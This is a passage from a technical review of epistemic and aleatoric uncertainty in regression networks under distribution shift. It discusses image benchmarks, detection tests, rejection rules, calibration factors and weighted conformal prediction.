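The split can still be useful for ranking inputs. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a paper on classification, proves that the spread of an "epistemically calibrated" model cannot encode bias, but argues against Jiménez and colleagues that users can still trust such a model locally. A similar argument holds in regression when the bias is small. If the squared bias is never more than 10 per cent of the noise variance, a well-fitted aleatoric term overstates the noise by at most 10 per cent, so it correctly ranks any two inputs whose noise variances differ by more than that. On the taxi data, the ensemble's average aleatoric estimate was well within this margin.

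The epistemic term can rank inputs correctly by error even when the bias is large, if the two grow together. In the curved example, the term is about a hundred times larger at x = 10 than at x = 0, and the error is also much larger. A user who rejected the inputs with the highest epistemic term would therefore reject those with the largest errors, although the predicted intervals would be far too narrow. In the oscillating example, the ranking fails because the term is low where the bias is high.

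Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Repeated measurements make this possible without knowing the noise. Take two independent readings, y and y′, at the same held-out input and multiply their errors:

E[(y − μ̄)(y′ − μ̄)] = (f − μ̄)².

The noise averages out because the two readings have independent errors. If the epistemic term ranks the held-out inputs correctly, the average product should rise from group to group when the inputs are grouped in order of that term. If the averages are also close to the epistemic term, its scale is right. When the bias is small, 100 pairs measure the average squared error of the mean to within about 10 per cent of the noise variance. The differences between paired readings, used earlier to detect a worn sensor, also provide a direct check on the aleatoric term.

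Averaging the signed errors of similar inputs can reveal bias without repeated readings, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. With noise variance 1, the average of 36 errors has a standard error of 0.17, so a bias of 0.5 would be noticeable.

Either check should use inputs from the region where predictions are needed. In the curved example, detecting the average squared bias of 0.02 within the training range would take about 10,000 pairs of readings. At x = 10, the product from a single pair averages 98 with a standard deviation of 14, so one pair would be enough.

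## What tests under real and simulated shifts have found

The evidence for the problems above comes mostly from algebra, small examples and controlled experiments. Larger tests show how much these problems matter in practice, but the tests measure different quantities. Coverage and log-likelihood assess the total predictive variance, not how it divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Testing that division requires known noise, which hardly any dataset with a realistic shift provides. Detection tests check whether a score is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, but not whether its scale is correct.

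### Eight image datasets

Until 2023, most work on uncertainty under distribution shift concerned classification. Gustafsson and colleagues name one close predecessor in regression, the Shifts benchmark, which Malinin, Band and colleagues published in 2021. Its two regression tasks are predicting weather from tabular data and predicting the motion of vehicles. The benchmark covers only ensemble methods and does not evaluate their calibration, so it does not show whether a 90 per cent interval still contains 90 per cent of outcomes after a shift.

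The 2023 benchmark addresses that question. Besides the cells and chairs described earlier, it has six tasks with real images:

- **Wealth:** estimate a region's wealth from a satellite image. Training and test images come from different African countries.
- **Heart:** estimate the volume of the left ventricle from an ultrasound image. Training uses the end of each contraction, when the volume is small, and testing uses the moment before contraction, when it is large.
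- **Brain:** count the tumour pixels in a slice of a brain scan. The split between training and test scans is random, so there is little shift.
- **Skin:** count the pixels that belong to a skin lesion. Training images come mainly from Austria and test images from Australia.
- **Tissue:** count the pixels that belong to cell nuclei in stained tissue. The test images come from a different institution with its own staining procedure.
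- **Buildings:** count the building pixels in an aerial photograph. Training uses two dense American cities and testing a more rural part of Europe.

The heart task is close to a tail shift because it selects cases by their target value. The other tasks change both the appearance of the images and the mix of targets.

All the methods use the same image network, ResNet-34. Comparing four of them shows what the epistemic and aleatoric terms each contribute. The version of conformal prediction used here gives every image the same interval length, based on the errors on validation images. An ensemble of five networks without variance heads uses only the epistemic term, a single network with a variance head uses only the aleatoric term, and an ensemble of five networks with variance heads uses both. The table gives the coverage of intervals that should contain 90 per cent of outcomes.

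| Test | Constant length | Epistemic term only | Aleatoric term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells, gap | 64% | 68% | 66% | 71% |
| Cells, tail | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| Chairs, no shift | 91% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Chairs, gap | 66% | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Chairs, tail | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Wealth | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Heart | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
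| Brain | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Skin | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Tissue | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% |
| Buildings | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% |

Every method was well calibrated without a shift, but none reached 90 per cent coverage on any of the real tasks. A fifth method, quantile regression, did no better overall. Coverage fell step by step as Gustafsson and colleagues widened the difference between the training and test ranges. They saw similar trends with 80 and 95 per cent intervals.

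The constant-length column is a useful baseline because those intervals cannot react to an unfamiliar image. On the heart and building tasks, using both terms raised coverage by 17 to 19 percentage points over that baseline, so the predicted uncertainty did respond to the shift, although not enough. On the chair tail test it added nothing. (The methods also differ in the accuracy of their means, so not all of a difference between columns comes from the uncertainty.)

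On the tissue task, variance heads reduced the ensemble's coverage from 81 to 55 per cent, even though they made its intervals longer on the validation images (1,109 pixels against 853). Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why methods with input-dependent intervals performed poorly on this task. One plausible reason is that the variance heads predicted far too little noise for tissue with unfamiliar staining. Less accurate mean predictions on those images would also lower coverage, and the benchmark does not report the test-set interval lengths that could distinguish these explanations.

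The calibration step also affects these results because it adds the same amount to both ends of every interval. Suppose an ensemble's raw interval extends 1 unit either side of the prediction for familiar images and 5 units for unfamiliar ones, and 4 units are needed on the validation set. Adding 3 gives 4 and 8, so the interval for unfamiliar images goes from five times as long to only twice as long. Multiplying by 4 would have given 4 and 20. Calibrating by addition therefore removes most of the warning that an image is unfamiliar when an ensemble's raw spread is much too small.

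### Coverage on the unfamiliar images

Overall coverage combines familiar and unfamiliar images, which hides how badly the intervals fail on the unfamiliar ones. In the chair tail test, two thirds of the test range lies inside the training range. If the targets are spread evenly and familiar images keep their 90 per cent coverage, those images contribute 60 percentage points to overall coverage. The ensemble with both terms reached 62 per cent, so its intervals would have contained the true angle for only about 5 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

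The same calculation gives about 27 per cent for the cell tail test, 39 per cent for the chair gap and 51 per cent for the cell gap, all far below what a user would expect from a 90 per cent interval. Gaps are easier because the training data include examples on both sides.

### Rejecting uncertain images

The benchmark also lets a model decline to predict when an uncertainty score is high. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the validation images exceed it. Their scores include the predicted variance of a single network (its aleatoric term), the epistemic term of the five-member ensemble, and a third score that uses neither term. For the third, they fit a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's internal features for the training images, and the model declines to predict for a test image whose features have a low density under that mixture.

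| Test | Images outside the training range | Rejected by aleatoric term | Rejected by epistemic term | Rejected by feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, gap | 50% | 3% | 9% | 51% |
| Cells, tail | 50% | 31% | 25% | 46% |
| Chairs, gap | 33% | 2% | 23% | 35% |
| Chairs, tail | 33% | 8% | 23% | 35% |

In the gap tests, the aleatoric term rejected a smaller share of images than on the validation set, so it did not detect the shift. In the cell tail test, it rejected slightly more images than the epistemic term. Both results fit the earlier section on variance heads, because the predicted variance tends to stay between familiar values in a gap between two familiar regions but can keep rising beyond the edge of the data.

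The epistemic term, measured as disagreement among five networks, changed in all four tests but failed to flag many of the unfamiliar images. Coverage on the images it did not flag was between 66 and 79 per cent. Feature density flagged about the right number, and coverage on the rest was close to 90 per cent. The networks' features therefore contained the information that these images were unfamiliar, but the disagreement among the networks captured only part of it.

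This success did not carry over to the real tasks. On the heart images, rejecting 35 per cent of the test set by feature density left coverage at 80 per cent, while rejecting 31 per cent by the epistemic term lowered it from 80 to 76 per cent. These figures imply that coverage was about 87 per cent among the images rejected by the epistemic term, higher than among those it accepted.

That result does not necessarily mean that the epistemic term failed. A high epistemic term also lengthens the interval, making it more likely to contain the outcome. Rejection then removes cases in which the ensemble's intervals already account for epistemic uncertainty. In the cell gap test, for instance, the intervals for about 96 per cent of the rejected images contained the true count. Coverage after rejection measures only how often the remaining intervals contain the outcome. Testing whether the epistemic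 term identifies the worst predictions would require comparing the errors of the rejected and accepted images, which the benchmark does not report.

### The 2026 rerun

Yi and Bessa repeated the tests on cells, chairs, skin lesions and buildings for a paper presented in 2026. They aimed for 95 per cent coverage and calibrated by multiplying the total variance by a single factor. This preserves any relative increase in variance at unfamiliar inputs. Their strongest baseline was an ensemble trained with the β-NLL loss at β = 0.5. The table gives its results, with errors and lengths in cells, degrees or pixels.

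| Test | Coverage | Root-mean-square error | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 0.94 | 4.82 | 12.48 |
| Cells, gap | 0.75 | 7.88 | 16.74 |
| Cells, tail | 0.56 | 24.28 | 22.02 |
| Chairs, no shift | 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| Chairs, gap | 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.46 |
| Chairs, tail | 0.65 | 6.46 | 1.39 |
| Skin | 0.84 | 446 | 728 |
| Buildings | 0.86 | 456 | 1,486 |

The pattern was the same three years later, with a better loss and a different calibration. From the unshifted chair test to the tail test, the error grew 19-fold, but the intervals became only 16 per cent longer. Almost all of the error on the tail test comes from the unfamiliar third of the images, where the root-mean-square error must be about 11 degrees. The intervals for those images could average at most 4.2 degrees, even if the intervals for the familiar images had zero length.

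On the tail tests, the ensemble did worse than a hypothetical network that predicts every value inside the training range perfectly and gives the nearest end of that range for every value outside it. That network would have an error of 5.0 degrees on the chair test, compared with the ensemble's 6.46, and about 20 cells on the cell test, compared with the ensemble's 24. In the gaps between two training ranges, the ensemble did much better than this baseline, so it had learned something that carried over to the values between them.

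The chair data also allow a rough check of the split, although nobody measured the noise. The error of 0.34 degrees without a shift includes any noise, so the noise has an average standard deviation of at most 0.34 degrees. The pictures are computer renderings of chair models at known angles, so there is no reason to expect much more noise at the ends of the range. The missing uncertainty in the tail test is therefore almost entirely epistemic, and the epistemic term was far too small.

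The same paper's new method, VeBNN, trains the noise estimate separately from the mean. It brought ensemble coverage closer to 95 per cent on all six shifted tests. The gains were sometimes tiny, as on the chair tail test, where coverage rose from 64.7 to 65.1 per cent. Some came with worse predictions, as on the chair gap test, where coverage rose from 75 to 80 per cent but the error more than doubled, from 2.37 to 5.53 degrees, and the intervals became four times as long.

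### Good coverage from a useless model

Coverage can mislead without interval length and error, as one baseline shows. A network trained with the "Natural" loss described earlier had 97 per cent coverage on the chair gap test, far better than any ensemble. But its intervals were 89 degrees long on average, and all the angles lie within a range of 90 degrees. Its error was 26 degrees, the same as answering "45 degrees" for every picture, so the network had evidently learned nothing from the images.

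In the cell gap test, the Natural network again had 97 per cent coverage, but its average error was 278,836 cells on images that contain at most 200. The spread between runs suggests that one run diverged and produced nearly all of this error. The error barely affected coverage because every miss counts the same, regardless of its size.

Log-likelihood penalises the size of a miss, but it can still favour an uninformative model. On the chair tail test, the Natural network scored −5.07 and the β-NLL ensemble −93.40, although the ensemble's error was only a quarter as large. The ensemble's score is a fair assessment of its stated probabilities, because its predictions were wrong by many standard deviations, but it is a misleading guide to which model to use. The ensemble would be the better choice if it were paired with a reliable way of recognising unfamiliar chairs.

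A Bayesian sampler can have the same problem. When the mean and variance were trained jointly, preconditioned Langevin sampling covered 93 per cent of the angles in the chair gap test, compared with 75 per cent for the ensemble. But its error was 34 degrees, worse than guessing the same angle every time. The error was equally large without any shift, so the sampler's coverage is weak evidence of how Bayesian inference handles unfamiliar inputs.

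### Which of the two terms rises

All these scores concern the total predictive variance. Yi and Bessa also plotted the epistemic and aleatoric terms separately for the cell tail test. In the jointly trained networks, both terms were small inside the training range and rose together outside it, both with ensembles and with Langevin sampling.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of VeBNN. The main text reports that both the aleatoric and epistemic terms increased under the shift, and attributes part of the increase to an undesirable inflation of the aleatoric term. The appendix reports that the epistemic term tended to be higher outside the training range while the aleatoric term remained stable, and suggests that VeBNN may therefore separate the two better. The paper gives no numbers for the separate terms on these images, so it does not show whether VeBNN fixes the problem.

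In the tail test, images with more than 150 cells probably have more true noise than most training images, and those with fewer than 50 probably have less. A correct aleatoric term should follow the noise in both directions. A rise at both ends would point to a fault in the variance heads. A term that stayed flat would also be wrong, though perhaps by less.

Determining whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty under shift requires known noise levels at the shifted inputs. Yi and Bessa test the separation on two datasets with known noise, but without a deliberate shift. The image benchmark includes a shift, but its noise levels are unknown.

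### Recognising data from another source

A detection test avoids this difficulty because it needs only a label for where each input came from. Procházka ran three such tests with regression networks:

- a network trained on pairs of everyday sentences, tested with news articles;
- a network trained on photographs of faces, tested with photographs of objects and animals;
- a network trained on the measured properties of red wines, tested with white wines.

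The measure is again the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a foreign input gets a higher score than a familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score is the epistemic term for the Bayesian last layers, the ensemble and dropout. For the network with a variance head, it is how far the predicted variance exceeds its usual level.

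| Source of the score | Text | Faces | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer posterior covariance | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Covariance trained for predictive score | 0.577 | 0.682 | 0.736 |
| Posterior formula applied afterwards to the same features | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.849 | 0.775 | 0.640 |
| Variance head | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.365 |

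The first two rows compare the same kind of matrix used for two different purposes. The covariance trained for predictive score absorbs the scatter of the training outputs, as explained earlier. It predicted familiar data better than the other covariance, by 0.06 to 1.28 nats, but was much worse at recognising foreign data. Choosing between the two by log-likelihood on familiar data would therefore select the worse detector.

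The third row shows that training for predictive score had not destroyed the information needed for detection. Procházka kept the trained network's features and computed a posterior covariance on top of them, which restored most of the lost detection. Features do not always contain a usable signal, as the heart results from the image benchmark show.

If each last-layer weight has its own variance and the correlations are left out, the posterior version does worse on text than the version trained for predictive score, at 0.708 against 0.833. The two were nearly equal on faces, and the posterior version was clearly ahead on wine. Much of the posterior's benefit in the table therefore depends on keeping the correlations, just as uncertainty in a gap did in the small network with three weights.

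The variance head's 0.365 on wine is below chance because it tended to predict lower variance for white wines than for red ones. A monitor that raised an alarm at high predicted variance would therefore have flagged red wines more often than white ones. This is not necessarily an error, since a variance head estimates noise, and tasters may agree about some white wines more than about the average red. But it shows that a low aleatoric term is not evidence that an input is familiar.

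These tests don't check whether the epistemic term is the right size, since multiplying it by a thousand would leave the AUROC unchanged. They also don't show that the foreign inputs caused large errors. For a news article or a picture of a lorry, there may be no meaningful right answer to compare with the prediction. White wine is the most realistic of the three cases because it has the same kinds of measurements and the same quality scale as red.

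### A gyroscope with simulated faults

A spacecraft engineering study reports both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty under sensor faults, a more practical kind of shift. A satellite's gyroscope measures how fast the satellite turns, but its readings contain a slowly changing bias. De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, trained a network to predict the correction. In their 100 simulated flights of about three hours each, an uncorrected gyroscope drifts by roughly 30 degrees.

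The network takes one second of readings from the gyroscope and two star trackers, which are cameras that determine the satellite's orientation from the stars. For each axis of rotation, it outputs a mean correction and a noise variance. On ordinary data, the network cut the average error in the rotation rate by 91 per cent. Its aleatoric intervals were slightly too narrow, with 63.8 per cent of outcomes within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a Gaussian. The epistemic term comes from an ensemble of five networks with different random starts.

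The simulated faults, which come in low, medium and high strengths, include noise that persists from one reading to the next, vibration, a sudden step and gradual drift in the gyroscope's bias, and star trackers that freeze on their last value for 2, 5 or 15 seconds. Both the aleatoric and epistemic terms rose as the faults grew stronger. Between normal and faulty operation, the distributions of the aleatoric term overlapped considerably, while those of the epistemic term overlapped very little. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term recognises faulty operation better. Their plots support this, but they report no detection scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

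A rise in the aleatoric term is partly correct here, because the faults corrupt the input and the right correction varies more for a given noisy reading than for a clean one. Adding a bias to the gyroscope while keeping the target the same also changes the relation between reading and correction, so epistemic uncertainty should rise too.

However, the aleatoric term alone became too large. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues divided each error by the predicted standard deviation and found that these ratios shrank towards zero as the faults became stronger, because the predicted noise grew faster than the errors. Adding the epistemic term would make the total even larger. In the image tests, the total predictive variance was much too small under shift, so no single correction factor would suit both cases.

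It is also unclear how unfamiliar the faulty readings were to the ensembles. The paper states that the perturbed data were not used in training, but elsewhere it describes retraining the ensembles with the perturbations while keeping the true bias unchanged. If the second statement describes the ensembles in the plots, their members disagreed because the task was harder, not because the inputs were unfamiliar. The excessive noise estimates fit the first statement somewhat better, because networks trained on faulty readings should have learned how large the resulting errors are.

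The study also used integrated gradients to trace which inputs drove the outputs. This method moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up each reading's effect on the output along the way. The gyroscope readings dominated both the mean correction and the aleatoric term, and the star trackers contributed almost nothing, with or without faults.

A fault alarm based on these terms could miss a frozen star tracker. If a network barely uses the star trackers, its mean and predicted noise will barely change when one freezes, and if all five networks behave this way, the epistemic term will not rise either. The study groups its results by fault strength, not type, so the clear rise in the epistemic term might come entirely from gyroscope faults. Running the simulator with one fault at a time would show which faults the ensemble can detect.

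## Using the two terms to decide when to trust a prediction

An input can be unfamiliar, badly predicted or worth measuring without being the other two. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a one-dimensional regression problem where the true function, the noise and the density of training inputs are all known. The function oscillates rapidly in one region, training points are few in another, and the noise is large in a third. The best score for avoiding large errors rejects the noisy region, the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs rejects the sparse one, and the best score for reducible error rejects inputs where the fitted curve is wrong. Two standard scores for choosing new data select still other inputs.

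| Decision | Best score with full knowledge | Computed quantity to start from |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm for unfamiliar inputs | Density of new inputs divided by density of training inputs | Distance or density in feature space, or the epistemic term |
| Decline to predict | Expected squared error | Total predictive variance |
| Choose new data | Expected fall in error over all future inputs | Epistemic term, adjusted for noise and for how common such inputs are |
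| Set interval widths | Distribution of the error | Total predictive variance, recalibrated |

### Raising an alarm

At any given rate of false alarms, no score catches more new inputs than the density ratio in the first row. That ratio does not depend on the outputs, whereas the epistemic term depends on how closely the data determine f. In the straight-line example with 10,000 training points near zero, the epistemic term at x = 10 is 0.0101. If the relation really is straight, this value is correct, and the prediction is typically within about 0.1 of the true mean. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs should still go off, because x = 10 is very far from the training inputs.

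Wizgall and colleagues show that an epistemic term's ability to detect a shift can depend heavily on the kind of shift. They trained 17 methods on white wines and used each method's epistemic term to pick out red ones. Red wines lie far from white wines in their measured properties, so distance to the training data alone had an AUROC of 0.98, and a deep ensemble had 0.97. When they compared only red and white wines at matched distances from the training data, the ensemble dropped to 0.67, dropout to 0.53 and the Laplace approximation to 0.42, which is worse than chance. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours still reached 0.95, so the measurements did distinguish the wines, but the epistemic terms captured little of the difference.

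Anyone with a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting can train such a classifier. Without those inputs, feature density and the epistemic term are both worth monitoring, since each can miss shifts that the other detects.

Success at flagging unfamiliar inputs is also weak evidence that a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, de Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024) left one class of photographs out of training at a time. With deep ensembles, they could detect the missing class with an AUROC of 0.70 using the epistemic measure and 0.69 using the aleatoric measure.

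Thresholds are usually set on familiar validation data, which fixes the false alarm rate but not the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. Suppose one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and the threshold flags half of the unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Among 1,000 inputs, there will be about 50 false alarms and 5 correct ones. Alarms are more informative in batches. If 200 images from a new scanner resemble the familiar data, about 10 should exceed the threshold, give or take 3, so 30 alarms would be strong evidence that the inputs have changed.

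### Declining to predict

Under squared error, the expected loss at an input is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. A user who only wants to avoid large errors should therefore reject the predictions with the highest total predictive variance, whether it is epistemic or aleatoric.

The epistemic term alone is a better score than the total when a declined case goes to someone who knows f better but faces the same noise. Suppose case A has an aleatoric term of 4 and an epistemic term of 0.1, case B has an aleatoric term of 0.5 and an epistemic term of 2, and all four values are correct. A has the higher total, but referring it to an expert who knows f exactly reduces the expected squared error by only 0.1, while referring B reduces it by 2.

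Paplhám and colleagues prove that these two rules are the ends of a single family. If a user limits both the average error and the average reducible error of the accepted predictions, the rule that accepts the most cases is to accept when

(1 − λ)·A(x) + λ·E(x) ≤ τ,

where A is the true noise part of the expected loss, E is the true reducible part, and λ lies between ½ and 1. The noise part counts only towards the first limit while the reducible part counts towards both, so E never gets less weight than A.

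This flexibility helps much less with computed terms. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates on the two image-classification datasets where the total and the reducible error clearly ranked inputs differently. In the median, the best sum was only 4 per cent closer to the optimum than the method's better single estimate on one dataset, and 9 per cent closer on the other. On most of their other datasets, the two rankings were so similar that the choice of score hardly mattered.

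Under distribution shift, a prediction can be wrong even though its epistemic and aleatoric terms are both small, and any of these rules would then accept it. Suppose a hospital accepts the 80 per cent of validation cases with the lowest total variance, and their average squared error is 1. The same threshold would accept the earlier input where four networks agreed on a value near 3 but the true value was 6, a squared error of about 9. Checking only the declined cases would miss these errors, so the hospital should also check a random sample of the accepted ones.

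### Choosing new data

The epistemic term is the natural starting point for choosing new measurements, but its value at an input does not show how much a measurement there would help elsewhere. If the epistemic variance at some input is v and the noise variance is s², one measurement reduces the epistemic variance there by

v² / (v + s²).

In this example, two regions both have a noise variance of 1, and a measurement in one gives no information about the other. The first region has v = 4 but contains only 1 per cent of future inputs, and the second has v = 1 and contains half of them. If a measurement is equally informative throughout its region, one in the first region reduces the average variance by 3.2 × 0.01 = 0.032. One in the second reduces it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost eight times as much. If the noise variance in the second region were 9, the reduction there would be 0.05.

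Paplhám and colleagues tested this approach on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. They used the labels to calculate the current model's reducible error on each image, and chose new training images by that error. On a collection of classification datasets, this did slightly worse than random choice, by a median of 0.2 to 4 per cent depending on how they trained the networks. On a task of guessing people's ages from photographs, it lowered the test error by 3 to 8 per cent compared with random choice. In both cases, choosing by simple scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally worked better. Even an exact estimate of the epistemic uncertainty at each input would therefore not always identify the most useful data to collect.

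Under shift, the pool of candidate measurements should include inputs from the new setting, weighted by how often they will occur. Some measurements should be chosen at random, because if an approximation gives wrong predictions with low epistemic uncertainty in a region, selection based on that uncertainty will never choose measurements there. The mean-field networks failed in this way on the turbine data.

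### Interval widths and scale factors

An interval for y must allow for both noise and error in the mean, so its width should depend on the total predictive variance. The usual fix for a poorly scaled total is to multiply it by a single factor that gives the intervals the right coverage on validation data. If the split between noise variance and epistemic variance is wrong, this can make the intervals worse at unfamiliar inputs. In the following example, the network overestimates the noise variance and underestimates the epistemic variance. Each sum gives the noise variance first.

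| Variance | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| True expected squared error | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Computed total | 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Total after one factor, 0.547 | 1.1 | 1.64 |
| Total after factors of 0.5 and 10 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

If the errors are Gaussian, a nominal 90 per cent interval at the unfamiliar inputs covers 61 per cent of outcomes before calibration and 47 per cent after it. Coverage fell because the overstated noise had partly compensated for the missing epistemic variance, and calibrating with a single factor removed that excess noise. Heiss and colleagues describe the same imbalance in ensembles of classifiers that are regularised too strongly. They used two factors, one for the members' individual predictions and one for the disagreement between them, which improved the log-likelihood loss by up to 15 per cent.

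Multiplying each term by its own factor solves the problem in the table, but familiar data alone may not be enough to determine the factors. If every validation input has an aleatoric term of 2 and an epistemic term of 0.01, factors of 0.55 and 0 fit as well as 0.5 and 10, because both pairs give a variance of 1.1. But the first pair also gives 1.1 at the unfamiliar inputs, where 11 is needed. The validation data must include some inputs with a high epistemic term.

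Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, apply the idea to regression. Their interval extends from the prediction by

γ₁ × (aleatoric width) + γ₂ × (epistemic width),

so it adds widths instead of variances. For each of about 4,000 ratios γ₂/γ₁, they find the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on the calibration data. They then keep the ratio with the lowest pinball loss, which rewards short intervals that still contain the outcomes. In a simulation with one input, intervals based only on the aleatoric width covered too few outcomes far from the bulk of the data, and those based only on the epistemic width became too long there. The combined intervals had about the right coverage throughout.

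On 17 real datasets, the combined intervals were on average 29 per cent shorter than those from deep ensembles alone and 13 per cent shorter than those from quantile regression alone. In the main comparison, which used other models, aleatoric-only intervals were 28 per cent longer than the combined ones, but only 3 per cent longer when their quantile models were also fitted to residuals. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came from a better noise estimate. The training, validation and test sets were random splits of the same data, so we cannot tell from these results how the factors carry over to a new setting.

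The fitted factors are also a poor guide to which uncertainty dominates. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the calibrated epistemic width was 8 times the aleatoric width with all the data and 250 times with a fifth of the data. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the dominant source was correctly identified. However, the second result used a ratio γ₂/γ₁ of 100, the highest value in their search grid, and taken literally it would mean that house prices have almost no noise. The epistemic width probably covered both kinds of uncertainty, since the calibration selects for a good total interval, which is possible even when the split is wrong.

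### Using information from the new setting

Conformal prediction uses held-out outcomes to set the width of prediction intervals, instead of assuming Gaussian errors. Each of n calibration points has a scaled error Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)|/σ(xᵢ), where σ² is the total predictive variance. The 90 per cent interval is μ(x) ± qσ(x), where q is the smallest value that is at least as large as 0.9(n + 1) of these errors. Coverage averages at least 90 per cent if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration points, but it isn't guaranteed at each input. Azizi and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a method that guaranteed coverage at every input would have to give infinitely long intervals.

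Under covariate shift, weights can restore the guarantee. Let w(x) be the density of x in the new setting divided by its density in the old one. For a new input x*, calibration point i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x*)],

and q is now the smallest value for which the points with Rᵢ ≤ q have a total weight of at least 0.9. If no value reaches 0.9, the interval is infinite.

Suppose 1 per cent of a laboratory's old images and half of its new ones are crowded. A crowded image then has a weight of 50 and a sparse one about 0.5. With 100 calibration images, one of them crowded, a new crowded image accounts for a third of the total weight, so its interval is infinite. With 1,000 calibration images, ten of them crowded, the interval is finite, but the weighted sample is only about as informative as 40 equally weighted images.

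The method needs the density ratio but no new outcomes. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate this ratio. If it gives an input a probability g of being new, the estimated ratio is proportional to g/(1 − g), and the constant cancels in the formula for pᵢ. Errors in this estimate weaken the guarantee. The method also requires that f and the noise stay the same and that every kind of new input occurs in the old data. In a gap or tail shift, the ratio is infinite in the missing region. After a noise shift, it is 1 everywhere, so the weights do not correct for the change. Jiménez and colleagues note that conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

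Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. In direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), which Lahlou and colleagues published in 2023, the second model learns from errors on data that the first model did not train on. Subtracting the noise from the second model's predictions leaves the reducible error. Unlike the epistemic term, the reducible error includes bias, and Jiménez and colleagues consider this the method's advantage.

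The subtraction requires a separate estimate of the noise, because the output of a well-fitted variance head already includes the squared bias, and subtracting it would remove the error the method is meant to measure. Small excesses over the noise are also hard to learn. If the noise variance is 1 and the squared bias is 0.1, individual squared errors have a standard deviation of more than 1.4, so estimating their average to within 0.05 takes about 800 of them. Despite the method's advantage in principle, Wizgall and colleagues found that their version of DEUP was one of the two weakest of the 17 methods at ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty.

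| Method | What it needs from the new setting | Does it separate the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| One scale factor | Labelled outcomes | No |
| Two scale factors | Labelled outcomes at inputs with varied epistemic terms | Only as well as the original terms do |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled inputs, all of kinds that occur in the old data | No |
| Direct error prediction | Labelled outcomes and a separate noise estimate | Yes, if the noise estimate is right |

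### Inputs chosen to pass the check

These methods assume that nobody chooses inputs with the uncertainty score in mind. If a fixed threshold misses 1 per cent of badly predicted inputs, someone who tries 300 independent variants of a bad input has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that passes. Someone with access to the network can search faster by following the gradient of the score.

Some networks can map different inputs to the same last-layer features. If the epistemic term is computed from those features, an unfamiliar input can get the same low value as a familiar one. Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and helped keep different inputs apart in their networks. For four methods that compute the epistemic term from a single network's features, it raised the rank correlation between that term and the true reducible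 error by about 0.1, but it did not help ensembles or dropout. They did not test deliberate attacks, and better separation on ordinary data does not guarantee protection from them.

The same selection can happen without an adversary. An engineer who searches thousands of designs for the highest predicted strength, and discards those with high uncertainty, tends to select designs whose predicted strength is too high despite low uncertainty. Measuring the chosen designs is therefore more informative than checking the model on random ones.

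### Do the terms carry separate information?

Using the two terms for different decisions makes sense only if they rank inputs differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rank correlation between the terms was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both, where 1 means identical rankings. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this would produce a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the methods had failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset.

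The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence of failure than the ImageNet result, because even a perfect method would produce highly correlated terms on CIFAR-10. Paplhám and colleagues used about fifty human labels per image and found a correlation of 0.87 between the true noise and the true reducible error there.

De Jong and colleagues avoid this problem by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They train classifiers on 1 to 100 per cent of the data, which should change only the epistemic term, and then shuffle a growing share of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric term. Their *disentanglement error* measures how far the correlations between each term and the accuracy are from their ideal values of 0 and 1, so a perfect score is 0. Deep ensembles with the entropy-based split had the lowest average error of the eight combinations tested, at 0.41, and the worst combination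 had 0.73. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric measure usually rose with more data, when it should have stayed constant.

This measure has two limitations for regression. It uses a correlation, which does not depend on the size of a change, so when accuracy rises, it penalises an aleatoric term that grows from 0.100 to 0.101 as much as one that doubles. Its ideal, that label noise should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, is also wrong for regression, because noisier outputs make the fitted mean less certain, as the straight-line example showed.

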